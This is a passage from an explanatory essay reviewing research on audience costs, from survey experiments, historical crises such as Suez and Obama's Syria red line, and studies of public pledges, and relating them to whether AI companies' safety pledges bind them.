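With no counterargument, 68.8 percent approved. Approval was almost 11 points lower, at 58.0 percent, among people who read about the broken agreements. The warning about construction jobs barely changed approval, which was 67.5 percent. These figures suggest that people care more about consistency than about jobs, but the results differ when people are divided by their opinion of free trade.

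| Opinion of free trade | Approval with no counterargument | Approval when restrictions broke an agreement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 |

Approval fell sharply only among people with no opinion on free trade. Supporters of free trade had less approval to lose, and opponents liked the restrictions too much to mind the broken agreement. People's views on trade affected approval much more than the broken agreement did. When respondents were given no counterargument, approval differed by almost 38 points between supporters and opponents of free trade.

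Chaudoin asked only some of his respondents the trade question, and with groups of this size the gap between a 5-point drop and a 14-point drop may be partly chance. Even the 14-point drop falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people with no opinion, the empty warning about "adverse consequences" also lowered approval, by 7.6 points. So their apparent preference for consistency may partly be a willingness to accept any argument.

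A follow-up experiment gives firmer support because Chaudoin randomly assigned which participants were prompted to think about the policy. Before reading the story, half of them answered questions about unemployment, including a loaded one about American workers losing their jobs to trade. This reminder of what was at stake removed most of the consistency effect. Learning of the broken agreement reduced approval by 10 points among people who had not answered the questions, but by only 2.4 points among those who had.

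In another follow-up, with about 500 people, Chaudoin varied the reason for objecting to the broken agreement. Some read that the United States would be going back on its word, some that Europe would retaliate, and some that a court would find the restrictions illegal. Each reason reduced approval by 10 to 12 points, but the effect of going back on one's word was the least statistically certain. Leaders may therefore lose approval for breaking a promise partly because people expect others to respond.

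Voters seem to treat candidates the same way. Chaudoin describes experiments by Tomz and Van Houweling (2012) in which candidates changed their positions on taxes or abortion. Voters thought less of them for it, but the effect was weaker among voters who cared a lot about the issue. If this holds for AI, a company that drops a safety pledge will lose little support among people who wanted it to move faster, and people who wanted it to stop may never have supported it.

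### Broken promises and incompetence

A president who threatens an invader and fails to stop the invasion may also look incompetent. Nomikos and Sambanis, in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), question whether earlier experiments had shown that voters punish empty threats to protect the nation's honor. Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, explains that people who read that a president backed down have to guess whether he learned something about the enemy, blundered, or had some other reason. People who read that the president stayed out will make different guesses, so the two groups differ in more than whether they read about a broken promise.

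Nomikos and Sambanis told survey respondents whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When success seemed likely, fewer people approved of staying out, and the approval gap between staying out and backing down narrowed. Nomikos attributes a 28 percent drop in approval to perceived incompetence, far more than to inconsistency.

How damaging this is depends on what competence means. Nomikos defines it as a leader's ability to get the outcome that the audience wants or expects. A president who passes up a war he would probably have won is incompetent in this sense even if he never promised anything, and the approval he loses is not part of an audience cost. But in Smith's model, voters punish a broken promise because it shows that the leader is incompetent. If Smith is right, removing everything due to competence also removes some of the audience cost.

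Another of their tests bears more directly on companies. Some of the American respondents read the usual story about a US president, while others read about the leader of a named foreign country. Respondents also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, which we would not expect if people punish empty threats to protect their own country's reputation. The measured audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because fewer people approved of foreign leaders who stayed out.

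Nomikos takes this as evidence against the reputational theory, and it seems to show that national honor is not the whole explanation. But the result is mildly encouraging for company pledges. A company cannot count on its customers to feel disgraced when it breaks a promise, though it may still face a general dislike of people who say one thing and do another.

### Breaking a promise to stay out

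Of these experiments, the closest match to a safety pledge is one Levy and colleagues ran in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans, also recruited through Mechanical Turk. They kept Tomz's story but added a president who promises to stay out and then goes to war. Their historical examples include Abraham Lincoln, who said he would not invade the South, and Woodrow Wilson, who campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War.

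The president in the experiment's story either threatened to send forces or said the country would stay out. He then either sent forces or did not.

| What the president first said | Approval if he sent no forces | Approval if he sent forces |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | 51% | 41% |
| The United States would send forces if the attack continued | 29% | 53% |

The president acts the same way within each column, so the difference comes from what he had said. He lost 22 points for dropping the threat and 12 for breaking the promise to stay out. The second penalty is significantly smaller, but it is the best evidence in these surveys that people can punish a broken promise of restraint.

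The estimated audience cost of breaking a promise to stay out may be too high. The experiment compares a president who broke that promise with one who threatened to fight and then did, and who may have received some credit for keeping his word. The right comparison would be with a president who said nothing and then sent forces, but the experiment did not include one. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that silence might produce a different reaction. The estimated audience cost of dropping a threat has the same problem, because the president used for comparison had said he would stay out and did.

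Levy and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the smaller penalty. People were 8 points more likely to assume that the president had acted on new information when he went in than when he backed out. They may also have taken "the United States would stay out" to mean only for now, whereas the president who made a threat had stated exactly what would trigger action. An if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky recommends is more like the threat, because the company names the capability that would trigger a pause, which makes it harder to claim afterward that it meant something else.

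The two kinds of broken promise also damaged the president in different ways. When he dropped a threat, the share of people who thought him incompetent rose by more than 30 points. When he broke a promise to stay out, it rose by only 8 points, and few people thought he had harmed the country's reputation. But in both cases, the share who doubted that other countries would believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points. People can evidently conclude that a leader's promises are less credible without judging him much less competent. For a company, this could mean that customers stay after a broken pledge but take the next one less seriously.

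### Excuses and party loyalty

A good excuse can remove the penalty. Levy and colleagues told some participants that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. This explanation raised approval of a president who dropped his threat from 29 percent to 65 percent, 14 points higher than approval of a president who had stayed out all along. For a president who broke his promise to stay out, a similar explanation raised approval from 41 percent to 51 percent, about the same as for one who had threatened force and used it.

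This experiment followed one by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who found a weaker version of the same result. In their survey, 33 percent of respondents approved of a president who never got involved, and 39 percent approved of one who backed down and cited new information. That difference could have been due to chance, but it gives no sign that respondents punished the president who backed down.

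In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, giving a reason for backing down and offering a substitute for the promised action did not reduce the audience cost. The president said that using force was not in the country's interests "at this time" and promised to use diplomatic pressure instead to make the invader withdraw. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports another experiment, in which an appeal to the national interest did reduce the punishment for backing down.

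One difference is that Levy and colleagues' story reported the new information as a fact, while Trager and Vavreck's president only gave his opinion. In a later survey, Levy and colleagues separated the new intelligence from the experts' agreement and found that each helped on its own, the intelligence slightly more. Outside endorsement may therefore not be essential, but in both cases the researchers assured readers that the president's reason was genuine. The public seldom gets that assurance. When Google dropped its weapons promise and cited global competition, people had to judge whether competition was the real reason.

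If excuses work this well, leaders have a motive to prepare them. That would make pledges less binding, since the leader usually knows more than the audience and can choose what to disclose. The success of excuses also fits Slantchev's argument that citizens have no reason to punish a retreat they would have made themselves. Citizens punish less when they think the leader had good information, and they would be harder to fool if they could check that information.

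Party loyalty affects the penalty for backing down less than one might expect. Trager and Vavreck found that Americans disliked presidents of either party going back on their word, and *Is There a Trump Effect?* found the same for Donald Trump, whose supporters were reputed to forgive him anything. Criticism from the opposition in Congress also did not measurably change the advantage of vague threats over specific ones.

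Party loyalty does change how popular a president is to begin with. Among Democrats, 56 percent approved of a Democratic president who stayed out of the conflict, and 17 percent approved of a Republican who did the same. This 39-point gap is larger than any audience cost in these experiments. A president who loses 16 points for an empty threat may therefore still be more popular with his own party than a consistent president from the other party.

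The president's party also affects how people judge the alternatives to backing down. When the war was lost, 47 percent approved of a Democratic president and 34 percent of a Republican. Trager and Vavreck argue that people expect Democrats to be reluctant to fight, and so infer that a Democrat who went to war had good reason. People may make a similar inference about companies. They may be more likely to believe that a safety limit has become unnecessary if they hear it from a company known for caution than from a less cautious rival.

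### From a survey answer to a real penalty

All these researchers made sure that people knew about the broken promise. Trager and Vavreck kept the main points of the story on the screen while people answered. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they set p, the chance that the audience notices, close to 1 and measured a, the penalty if it does. If only a third of the public had heard about the empty threat in Tomz's story, and everyone else judged the president as though he had stayed out, his 16-point penalty would shrink to about 5 points.

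Chaudoin's survey suggests that people easily miss a broken promise. At the end of the survey, which took about nine and a half minutes on average, he asked people to pick out the argument against import restrictions that they had read earlier. A third of those who had read that the restrictions would break trade agreements got it wrong, even with only four options.

Outside a survey, people also hear arguments about the news. A president can defend himself for weeks, his opponents can keep raising the issue, and journalists can stop covering it. Trager and Vavreck expect these influences to make audience costs harder for a president to control than in their experiment. The surveys can't show whether these influences would make audience costs larger or smaller, or how long the costs would last, because people answered minutes after reading the story.

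Lower approval may not cost a president votes, because a voter who dislikes how he handled one crisis may still prefer him to the other candidate. None of these experiments involved a company or its customers. Most of the evidence comes from Americans, and Chaudoin's respondents were 32 years old on average. Consistent results across several American samples give more confidence in the findings for Americans, but they are little evidence of how people in other countries would respond.

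A pledge can still bind a leader who overestimates the penalty for breaking it. In 2006, Tomz and three students interviewed members of the British House of Commons and gave 47 of them nearly the same story, with a British prime minister. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59 percent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read that he stayed out. The sample is tiny, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 points, but these politicians clearly thought empty threats were dangerous. They may have overestimated the danger, since just under half of the respondents in Tomz's American survey disapproved.

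The politicians were less sure that democracy made backing down more dangerous. When asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after retreating from a threat, 46 percent chose the democrat, 32 percent chose the dictator and 22 percent saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator said that he has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong. Many added that losing office is worse for a dictator, who is often killed when ousted, than for a prime minister, who can retire.

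## Historical crises and the costs leaders actually paid

The British politicians in Tomz's interviews thought empty threats were dangerous. If most leaders think so, they will avoid the retreats that would be punished most, so historians will seldom see those penalties.

### Why counting punished retreats misleads

Suppose 100 leaders can each make a threat they would rather not carry out, and fighting would hurt each of them as much as losing 10 points of approval. Fifty have harsh audiences and would lose 30 points by backing down, while the other fifty have lenient audiences and would lose 4. No leader with a harsh audience will back down, because fighting would hurt them less. The leaders with lenient audiences all bluff, and opponents call half of the bluffs, so 25 of them back down.

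A historian who studied those retreats would find an average loss of 4 points, although the average penalty facing all 100 leaders is 17. If the polls could not detect a 4-point change, the historian would conclude that nobody is ever punished. If two leaders with harsh audiences misjudged them and also backed down, the average loss across the 27 retreats would be about 6 points. Punishment would still look rare and mild, but those two cases would show how large it can be.

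Leaders take care to avoid audience costs, so scholars have to look for the effects of a penalty that they may not observe directly. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco report that this problem led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. They credit the label to Kenneth Schultz, whose 2012 contribution to the debate was titled *Why we needed audience costs and what we need now*. Astronomers similarly infer dark matter from its pull on things they can see.

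### Suez and other crises since 1945

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argue that the selection problem is a weak explanation for the lack of evidence of audience costs. Leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can check what happened to those leaders afterward. Historians can also read the documents to see whether leaders and their opponents reasoned as the theory predicts.

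They surveyed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and chose those most likely to support the theory. They found no clear case of a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. Such a case would have been ideal evidence, because the public's anger could hardly have been about the lack of a war.

"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) gives four reasons why audience costs rarely matter in real crises. Leaders seldom make threats that leave them no way out. Citizens care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. They also care about national honor, so a humiliation abroad angers them whether or not their leader promised to prevent it. Finally, the authoritarian rulers who receive the threats seldom think about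 the other leader's voters in the way the theory requires.

Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal in July. Britain and France wanted it back and secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, which would give them a pretext to intervene. They then gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops guard it. Nasser refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but the United States threatened to deny Britain the dollars it needed to support the pound. On November 6, the two countries began to withdraw.

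British prime minister Anthony Eden failed to enforce a public ultimatum during the Suez crisis of 1956, yet his ratings held up. That September, 34 percent of Britons favored an ultimatum backed by troops and 49 percent opposed one. In the first days of the fighting, 37 percent thought military action was right and 44 percent thought it wrong. Shortly after the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how Eden had handled the situation. He resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent in March 1957.

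Eden's critics mostly attacked him for using force at all and for lying to Parliament about Israel. The Labour opposition objected as soon as he made the threat, so its anger was closer to what Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost than to a penalty for inconsistency. The retreat mainly upset a small group of Conservatives who had wanted force from the beginning. British public opinion also made Eden's threat less believable to Nasser, who saw film of a huge antiwar rally in London and dropped his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

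Suez is not a decisive test of audience costs. British troops did land, so some voters may have felt that Eden had tried to keep his word, although Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain argued that the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum. We also can't tell from the polls how popular Eden would have been if he had never issued it. If voters were relieved to be out of a war, they might have liked him even better without the ultimatum.

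Jimmy Carter lost support after he threatened Iran with military action over its American hostages in April 1980 and then abandoned a rescue attempt. But the public had turned against his handling of the crisis before he made that threat. In January, 58 percent already thought he should have taken stronger action. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions fell short of his threats, but pollsters never asked about that, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence.

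The most direct sign that a leader feared the penalty for backing down from a public pledge comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On September 4, 1962, John F. Kennedy warned of the "gravest issues" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that it had, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. A week later he and his brother Robert agreed that Congress would have impeached him if he hadn't acted.

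Snyder and Borghard treat the audience costs of Kennedy's public warning as a secondary effect. Even before the missiles were discovered, 70 percent of Americans wanted tougher action against Cuba, and Kennedy had issued the warning partly to satisfy his hawkish critics. He might have faced impeachment for inaction even without the warning. The episode also illustrates the selection problem, because Kennedy did act, and what Congress would have done otherwise is unknown.

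### Older crises and the replies to the historians

In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) looked at crises going back to the nineteenth century. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, he chose crises that involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy, and ended without war. Slantchev (2012) summarizes Trachtenberg's conclusions in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*: democratic leaders prefer not to limit their options by making public commitments, their opponents ignore such commitments, and other factors better explain who wins.

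Slantchev finds the first two conclusions hard to reconcile, because leaders would have no reason to avoid public commitments that don't bind them, and an opponent would have to be remarkably dense to ignore ones that do. He accepts that leaders prefer to avoid public commitments but thinks this shows they are worried about a real cost.

Slantchev also doubts some of Trachtenberg's evidence that opponents ignored public statements. In 1878 Britain threatened war to make Russia moderate its demands after its victory over the Ottoman Empire. Trachtenberg argued that the Russians already believed Britain would fight. Slantchev replies that they still had to learn how much they would need to concede to prevent war, and they could have learned this from Britain's public statements. The evidence that those statements made no difference comes from the Russian ambassador, who advised his government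 not to be provoked by them. After Russia gave way, his career was ruined because Russians blamed him for the humiliation.

In another of Trachtenberg's cases, the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats against France. The German government then backed down and suffered politically for accepting what the public saw as a humiliating defeat. The theory's critics say such cases are missing, but this one is ambiguous in the same way as Carter's, because Germans may have been angry about the broken threat or simply about the defeat.

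Gartzke and Lupu, in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, object to searching historical records for evidence of audience costs. A leader who deliberately put his reputation at stake would have good reason not to write down his plan, because a public that learned of it might not punish him for backing down. He might also act on instinct and never put his reasoning into words. The absence of a memo is therefore weak evidence that he had no such motive. They add that if journalists fail to tell the public about a commitment, the audience cost may never arise, and historians who search newspapers for it will also be misled.

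These objections are fair, but they make the theory hard to refute. Gartzke and Lupu, who are ambivalent about audience costs, concede that critics can count this against the theory. Gleditsch, a political scientist at the University of Essex, calls it a "red flag" if nobody can find clear cases of leaders punished for breaking commitments.

Fearon also claimed less than many of his followers did. He treated the idea that democracies have higher audience costs as a "plausible working hypothesis", and his model doesn't depend on it. Evidence that democracies have no advantage in crises therefore counts against that hypothesis but doesn't settle whether leaders face audience costs when they back down.

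### What the statistics show

Statistical studies can test whether audience costs affect who wins a crisis without observing a leader being punished. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, used data on militarized disputes, political institutions and national strength. Their results strongly supported Fearon's model overall, but stronger countries also tended to do better. Under the model, strength that everyone can observe should have no such effect once a crisis has begun.

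Democracies might win disputes for reasons other than audience costs. Snyder and Borghard suggest that democracies may analyze policy better and so choose their targets more carefully. Schultz argued that a threat is more convincing when the opposition party supports it, because this shows the other country that the one making the threat is united. Gartzke and Lupu add that whatever made a country democratic may also have made it successful.

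In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) found that many of the disputes in the standard datasets involved no relevant threat. A clash between border patrols, for instance, involves no promise that a leader could break. In a dataset limited to explicit demands backed by threats of force, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

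One possible explanation is that many autocrats also have audiences. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that senior officials can punish a dictator if they can organize against him and expect to keep their own positions after he falls. Soviet officials could do this in 1964, when they removed Nikita Khrushchev, but not under Stalin, who controlled the secret police. Weeks found that democracies were no better at making credible threats than most autocracies. The main exceptions were regimes where one person held all the power, along with some monarchies and unstable regimes. If she is right, a small audience that can act together may restrain a leader as well as millions of voters can. For a company, a board that can dismiss the chief executive might matter more than many annoyed users.

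Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to measure audience costs without assuming that democracies have more of them. They used monthly records of disputes between 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. Their model assumes that each country considers what its opponent will do now and later, and they estimated the audience costs that best explained how often countries started disputes and backed down. Because the model includes leaders' efforts to avoid audience costs, they could use leaders' caution to estimate those costs.

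The study estimated a cost of backing down for all 125 countries. The estimates were higher on average for democracies, but the link was weak, and some autocracies, such as Belarus and Turkmenistan, also had high estimated costs.

| Type of country | Average estimated audience cost |
|---|---|
| More democratic, no rival state, directly elected leader | 17 |
| More democratic, with a rival state | 14 |
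| Autocratic, with legal rules for removing the leader | 12 |
| Autocratic, without such rules | 8 |

The figures are in the model's units and don't correspond to votes or approval. The "more democratic" group includes some countries that are only partly democratic. Among countries that had no rival and did not directly elect their leader, those with a free press had high audience costs, as Slantchev's theory predicts. Countries with a rival had lower audience costs, perhaps because voters who live with a constant threat give their leader more freedom to avoid a war. South Korea, Israel and India all had moderate audience costs compared with other democracies.

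A higher audience cost made a country less likely to back down in 78 percent of cases and made its opponent more likely to back down in 75 percent. Higher audience costs could still be harmful. Raising Lebanon's made its disputes with Israel less frequent but three to four months longer, so the two countries spent more time in conflict overall.

These estimates are the best available answer to the selection problem, but they measure something broader than the cost of a broken pledge. In the model, a country incurs the cost whenever it backs down before its opponent does, whether or not its leader made a threat. The model also has no separate term for what the country gives up by conceding, so the estimates may include some of that loss. They show that countries behave as though backing down is costly, but not how much of the cost comes from having made a public promise.

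### Obama's red line in Syria

The best-known recent retreat from a red line began at a press conference on August 20, 2012. Asked about Syria's civil war, Barack Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be "a red line for us" and would change his calculus. He warned of "enormous consequences" but didn't say what they would be. On August 21, 2013, Syrian government forces attacked suburbs of Damascus with the nerve agent sarin. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400.

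Obama prepared to launch missile strikes. After the British Parliament voted against taking part, he announced on August 31 that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. It became clear that he would probably lose the vote. In September, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama asked Congress to postpone the vote. Syria signed the treaty banning chemical weapons and handed over about 1,300 tons of declared materials over the following months. Obama never ordered the strikes. Syria had not given up everything, and its forces used sarin again in 2017.

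In a Pew Research Center survey in early September 2013, 63 percent of Americans opposed airstrikes and 28 percent favored them. After Obama delayed the strikes and pursued diplomacy, Pew found that 67 percent approved of the decision and 23 percent disapproved. His overall approval rating stayed in the mid-40s. These figures fit Wolf's description of a retreat that the public largely welcomed. But a Washington Post–ABC News poll that month found that just over half of Americans disapproved of how he had handled Syria, so people could like the outcome and still disapprove of how he reached it.

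Americans may still have minded that Obama broke his word. Suppose, as an invented example, that carrying out unpopular strikes would have lowered his approval by 12 points and going back on his word lowered it by 7. Retreating would have left him 5 points better off than striking, so polls would have shown that the decision was popular despite the 7-point loss for breaking his word. Measuring that loss would require knowing how Americans would have rated him if he had made the same deal with Russia without ever mentioning a red line.

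The extent of Obama's retreat is also debatable. He didn't use force, but his threat may have helped persuade Syria to surrender most of its chemical weapons. The president in Trager and Vavreck's experiment, by contrast, offered diplomacy instead of force and got nothing for it. Many of Obama's critics worried more about foreign governments than about American voters. They argued that other countries would take his next warning less seriously, a loss of credibility that American opinion polls can't measure.

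### Bush's tax pledge

George H. W. Bush broke a pledge that most voters wanted him to keep. He said "Read my lips: no new taxes" when he accepted the Republican presidential nomination in August 1988. Two years later, facing a large budget deficit and a Democratic Congress, he agreed to a budget that raised several taxes, including income tax, whose top rate rose from 28 to 31 percent.

House Republicans, led by Newt Gingrich, rebelled against Bush and helped defeat the first version of the budget. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls fell from about three-quarters in late August 1990 to just over half in mid-October. Pat Buchanan made the broken pledge a central issue in the 1992 New Hampshire primary and won 37 percent of the vote against Bush. That year Bush called the tax deal the biggest mistake of his presidency, and in November he lost the election.

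Even so, the broken pledge can't explain all of this. Bush's approval was unusually high in August because he had just sent troops to protect Saudi Arabia from Iraq, and some decline was likely. It climbed to 89 percent after victory in the Gulf War, only months after he signed the tax increase. A recession then hurt him badly. Voters who disliked taxes would also have been unhappy with a president who raised them without having promised not to. In Syria the policy effect worked against the consistency effect and could hide it, but here both hurt the president, so the penalty for inconsistency is easy to exaggerate.

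The wording of the pledge probably made things worse for Bush. It was short and allowed no exceptions, and every taxpayer could tell he had broken it. Buchanan and the Democrats both gained by repeating it. Eden's critics had much less to gain by attacking his failure to follow through, because most of them had never wanted him to.

### Why leaders prefer to be vague

Few leaders facing a war speak as plainly as Bush did about taxes. Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that states rarely tie their hands, because a leader who can't back down may have to fight a war that nobody wants. In his view, they would rather be less believable and keep a way out. When they need to convince an opponent, he expects them to prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to change their minds.

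Reiter uses alliances as his main example of commitments that look firmer than they are. In the book's *Introduction* (2025), he reports that every alliance treaty since 1945 has language that lets a member stay out of a war without clearly breaking the treaty. The NATO treaty, for instance, commits each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked. Reiter finds no clear violations of any of these treaties, which is less impressive given how hard they are to violate.

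Vague threats leave leaders room to choose their response. Kennedy's warning about Cuba didn't say how he would respond. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out to colleagues that they had promised only to act, and suggested that a blockade and close surveillance might be enough. Snyder and Borghard list other ways leaders have avoided carrying out a threat. They can say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind they had warned about, that a concession elsewhere has settled the matter, or that they will respond later by other means.

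In the earlier worked example, a vague pledge reduces the expected cost of retreating, p × a, in two ways. The audience is less likely to agree that the leader broke a promise, and Trager and Vavreck found that audiences punish leaders less for breaking a vague promise even when the breach is clear. But a vague pledge should also bring the leader a smaller benefit, B, because listeners know it would be easy to back out of.

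Scholars disagree about why leaders avoid firm commitments. Reiter thinks leaders avoid tying their hands because at least some methods of doing so would work. If so, the scarcity of firm commitments is indirect evidence that breaking one carries audience costs, much as Slantchev argues. Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid empty threats mainly because they are bad policy, whatever voters think of inconsistency. Both motives lead to the same vague statements, so the wording alone can't show which motive explains them.

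Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, where being trapped can lead to national destruction. In other cases, he expects people to weigh credibility against flexibility and sometimes choose credibility. Bush chose credibility in 1988, when he needed to convince conservatives who doubted him.

The audience may also forget the loopholes in a vague warning. Obama had never said what the "enormous consequences" would be, but his critics treated his warning as a promise to use force. In September 2013 he said, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," but by then most people thought of it as his.

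## Experiments on people who commit themselves in public

Obama's critics held him to a red line that he said the world had set. If people also hold themselves to what they have said, a public pledge could bind them even without any audience cost. Psychologists and economists have tested this since the 1950s, usually on students with little at stake.

### Judging lines under pressure

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but each student was also shown or told the answers of three other people, and on 24 of each student's 36 trials all three answers were wrong. In the face-to-face version, the three people were working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions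 and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, which the experimenters controlled.

Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned the others'. They wrote it on a Magic Pad (a toy whose plastic cover erases the writing when lifted), on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, or on a signed sheet that they handed in.

| How students recorded their own answer | Average errors, anonymous | Average errors, face to face |
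|---|---|---|
| No record | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Pad, erased after each trial | 3.90 | – |
| Unsigned sheet, thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed sheet, handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

In the anonymous version, writing an answer that nobody else would see cut errors by about a third. Writing it on paper cut them by more than three-quarters, and signing the paper made no further difference. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets still felt that others could see what they had written. If so, a little under half of the improvement from writing on paper came from private commitment and the rest from feeling observed. But a lasting record may also work because it is harder to ignore. Each group also had only 11 to 13 students.

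The students were defending a fact they could see for themselves, moments after writing it down, whereas a company that pledges to pause is committing itself to future conduct at a cost it doesn't yet know. Another result may be more relevant to the company's situation. In half of the test, the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, which made students less sure of themselves. Students who began with this half made more errors over the whole test, an average of 5.7 compared with 4.1 for those who began with the other half. Deutsch and Gerard thought that giving in once made it easier to give in again.

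### What might hold people to their word

Deutsch and Gerard's explanation was that people expect themselves to be consistent, and feel guilty or anxious when they aren't. People may also want to look consistent to others. This second motive resembles an audience cost, except that the only penalty is other people's low opinion.

A third explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have two inconsistent thoughts, so they change one of them. Someone who keeps saying in public that a technology is dangerous might come to believe it more firmly. But dissonance doesn't always make people keep their pledges, because someone who has broken one can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the pledge never made sense.

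Psychologists have usually tested the theory by having students write an essay against their own views. They tell some students that they are free to refuse and instruct others to write. Students who had no choice can blame the instruction, so the theory predicts that those who chose to write will change their views more. In a 1983 experiment with 10 students in each condition, choice had a very large effect.

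Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment with some improvements. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students who argued against their own views wrote in favor of raising tuition fees, and a comparison group wrote about something neutral. Students told they could refuse felt freer to do so, but this made no difference to their views. Their average support for the policy afterward was 2.60 on a nine-point scale, compared with 2.66 for students given no choice.

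Both figures were higher than the 2.14 for students who wrote the neutral essay. Arguing for a position therefore moved students toward it by about half a point, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The students may have found some of their own arguments persuasive. Discomfort doesn't seem to explain the shift, because although students who argued against their own views felt more conflicted, the most conflicted among them supported the policy least.

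If that carries over to companies, people who spend months writing and defending a safety framework may come to believe in it slightly more. The experiment can't show whether an audience would strengthen the effect, because Vaidis and colleagues did not vary who would see the essays.

### Pledges outside the laboratory

Environmental campaigners often ask people to pledge to recycle or save energy. Studies of these pledges had produced mixed results, so Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) combined them in a meta-analysis, *Commitment and Behavior Change*. They found that, overall, pledges changed several kinds of behavior, especially when combined with other methods. In those combinations it is harder to tell how much the pledge itself contributed, since a household that promises to save energy may also be getting reminders or feedback on how much it uses.

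Oaths and pledges to be honest also have a small effect, increasing honesty by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average in *Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments on cheating and lying. In weight-loss programs, commitments seem to work better when people make them publicly, but the trials are few and vary in quality.

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics can't treat. In a field experiment reported in *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing*, Meeker, Knight and colleagues (2014) recruited 14 clinicians at five Los Angeles clinics and randomly chose seven to display a poster-sized letter in their examination rooms for 12 weeks. Each letter carried the clinician's photograph, signature and promise to avoid prescribing antibiotics that were likely to do more harm than good.

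Before the trial, both groups prescribed antibiotics in about 43 percent of the cases where guidelines advised against them. While the letters were up, the rate fell to 33.7 percent among clinicians who displayed one and rose to 52.7 percent among those who didn't. The letters reduced unnecessary prescribing by 19.7 percentage points after adjustment for the small initial difference between the groups. Clinicians didn't appear to change their diagnoses to justify prescriptions.

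Half of that effect comes from the rise in the comparison group, and the 12 weeks included only 235 relevant visits. The letter also explained to patients why antibiotics might not help, so some may have stopped asking for them. No clinicians made the same promise privately, so the trial can't separate the effect of making a commitment from the effect of displaying it.

A much larger trial in England found no benefit. In *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*, Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 196 general practices or groups of practices to carry on as usual, display posters based on the Los Angeles letter, or combine the posters with a recorded telephone message. Nearly 900 doctors agreed to take part. Practices with posters alone dispensed about 6 more antibiotic items per 1,000 patients than the comparison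 group, with a margin of error from 10 fewer to 21 more.

This trial counted all antibiotics, which would dilute any effect on unnecessary ones, but that probably doesn't explain the result. Practices had been dispensing 463 items per 1,000 patients. An estimated 46 percent of antibiotics in English primary care were for respiratory infections, and as many as half of those may have been unnecessary. If the posters had reduced unnecessary prescriptions by the same proportion as in Los Angeles, the practices would have dispensed roughly 40 fewer items per 1,000 patients, a drop well outside the margin of error.

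The way doctors made the commitment may matter more. In Los Angeles, a research coordinator visited the clinics, took the photographs and obtained each clinician's consent in person. In England, practices sent in a photograph and a handwritten name, without a signature, and the researchers made the posters. Sallis and colleagues couldn't be sure that the doctors had completed them personally or even seen them. English appointments also last about 10 minutes, half as long as American ones, which leaves less time to explain a refusal. In France, few of the doctors who displayed a similar charter in their waiting rooms felt that it committed them publicly, according to *French general practitioners’ and patients’ acceptability of a public commitment charter*. Patients didn't always read it, and doctors could forget it was there.

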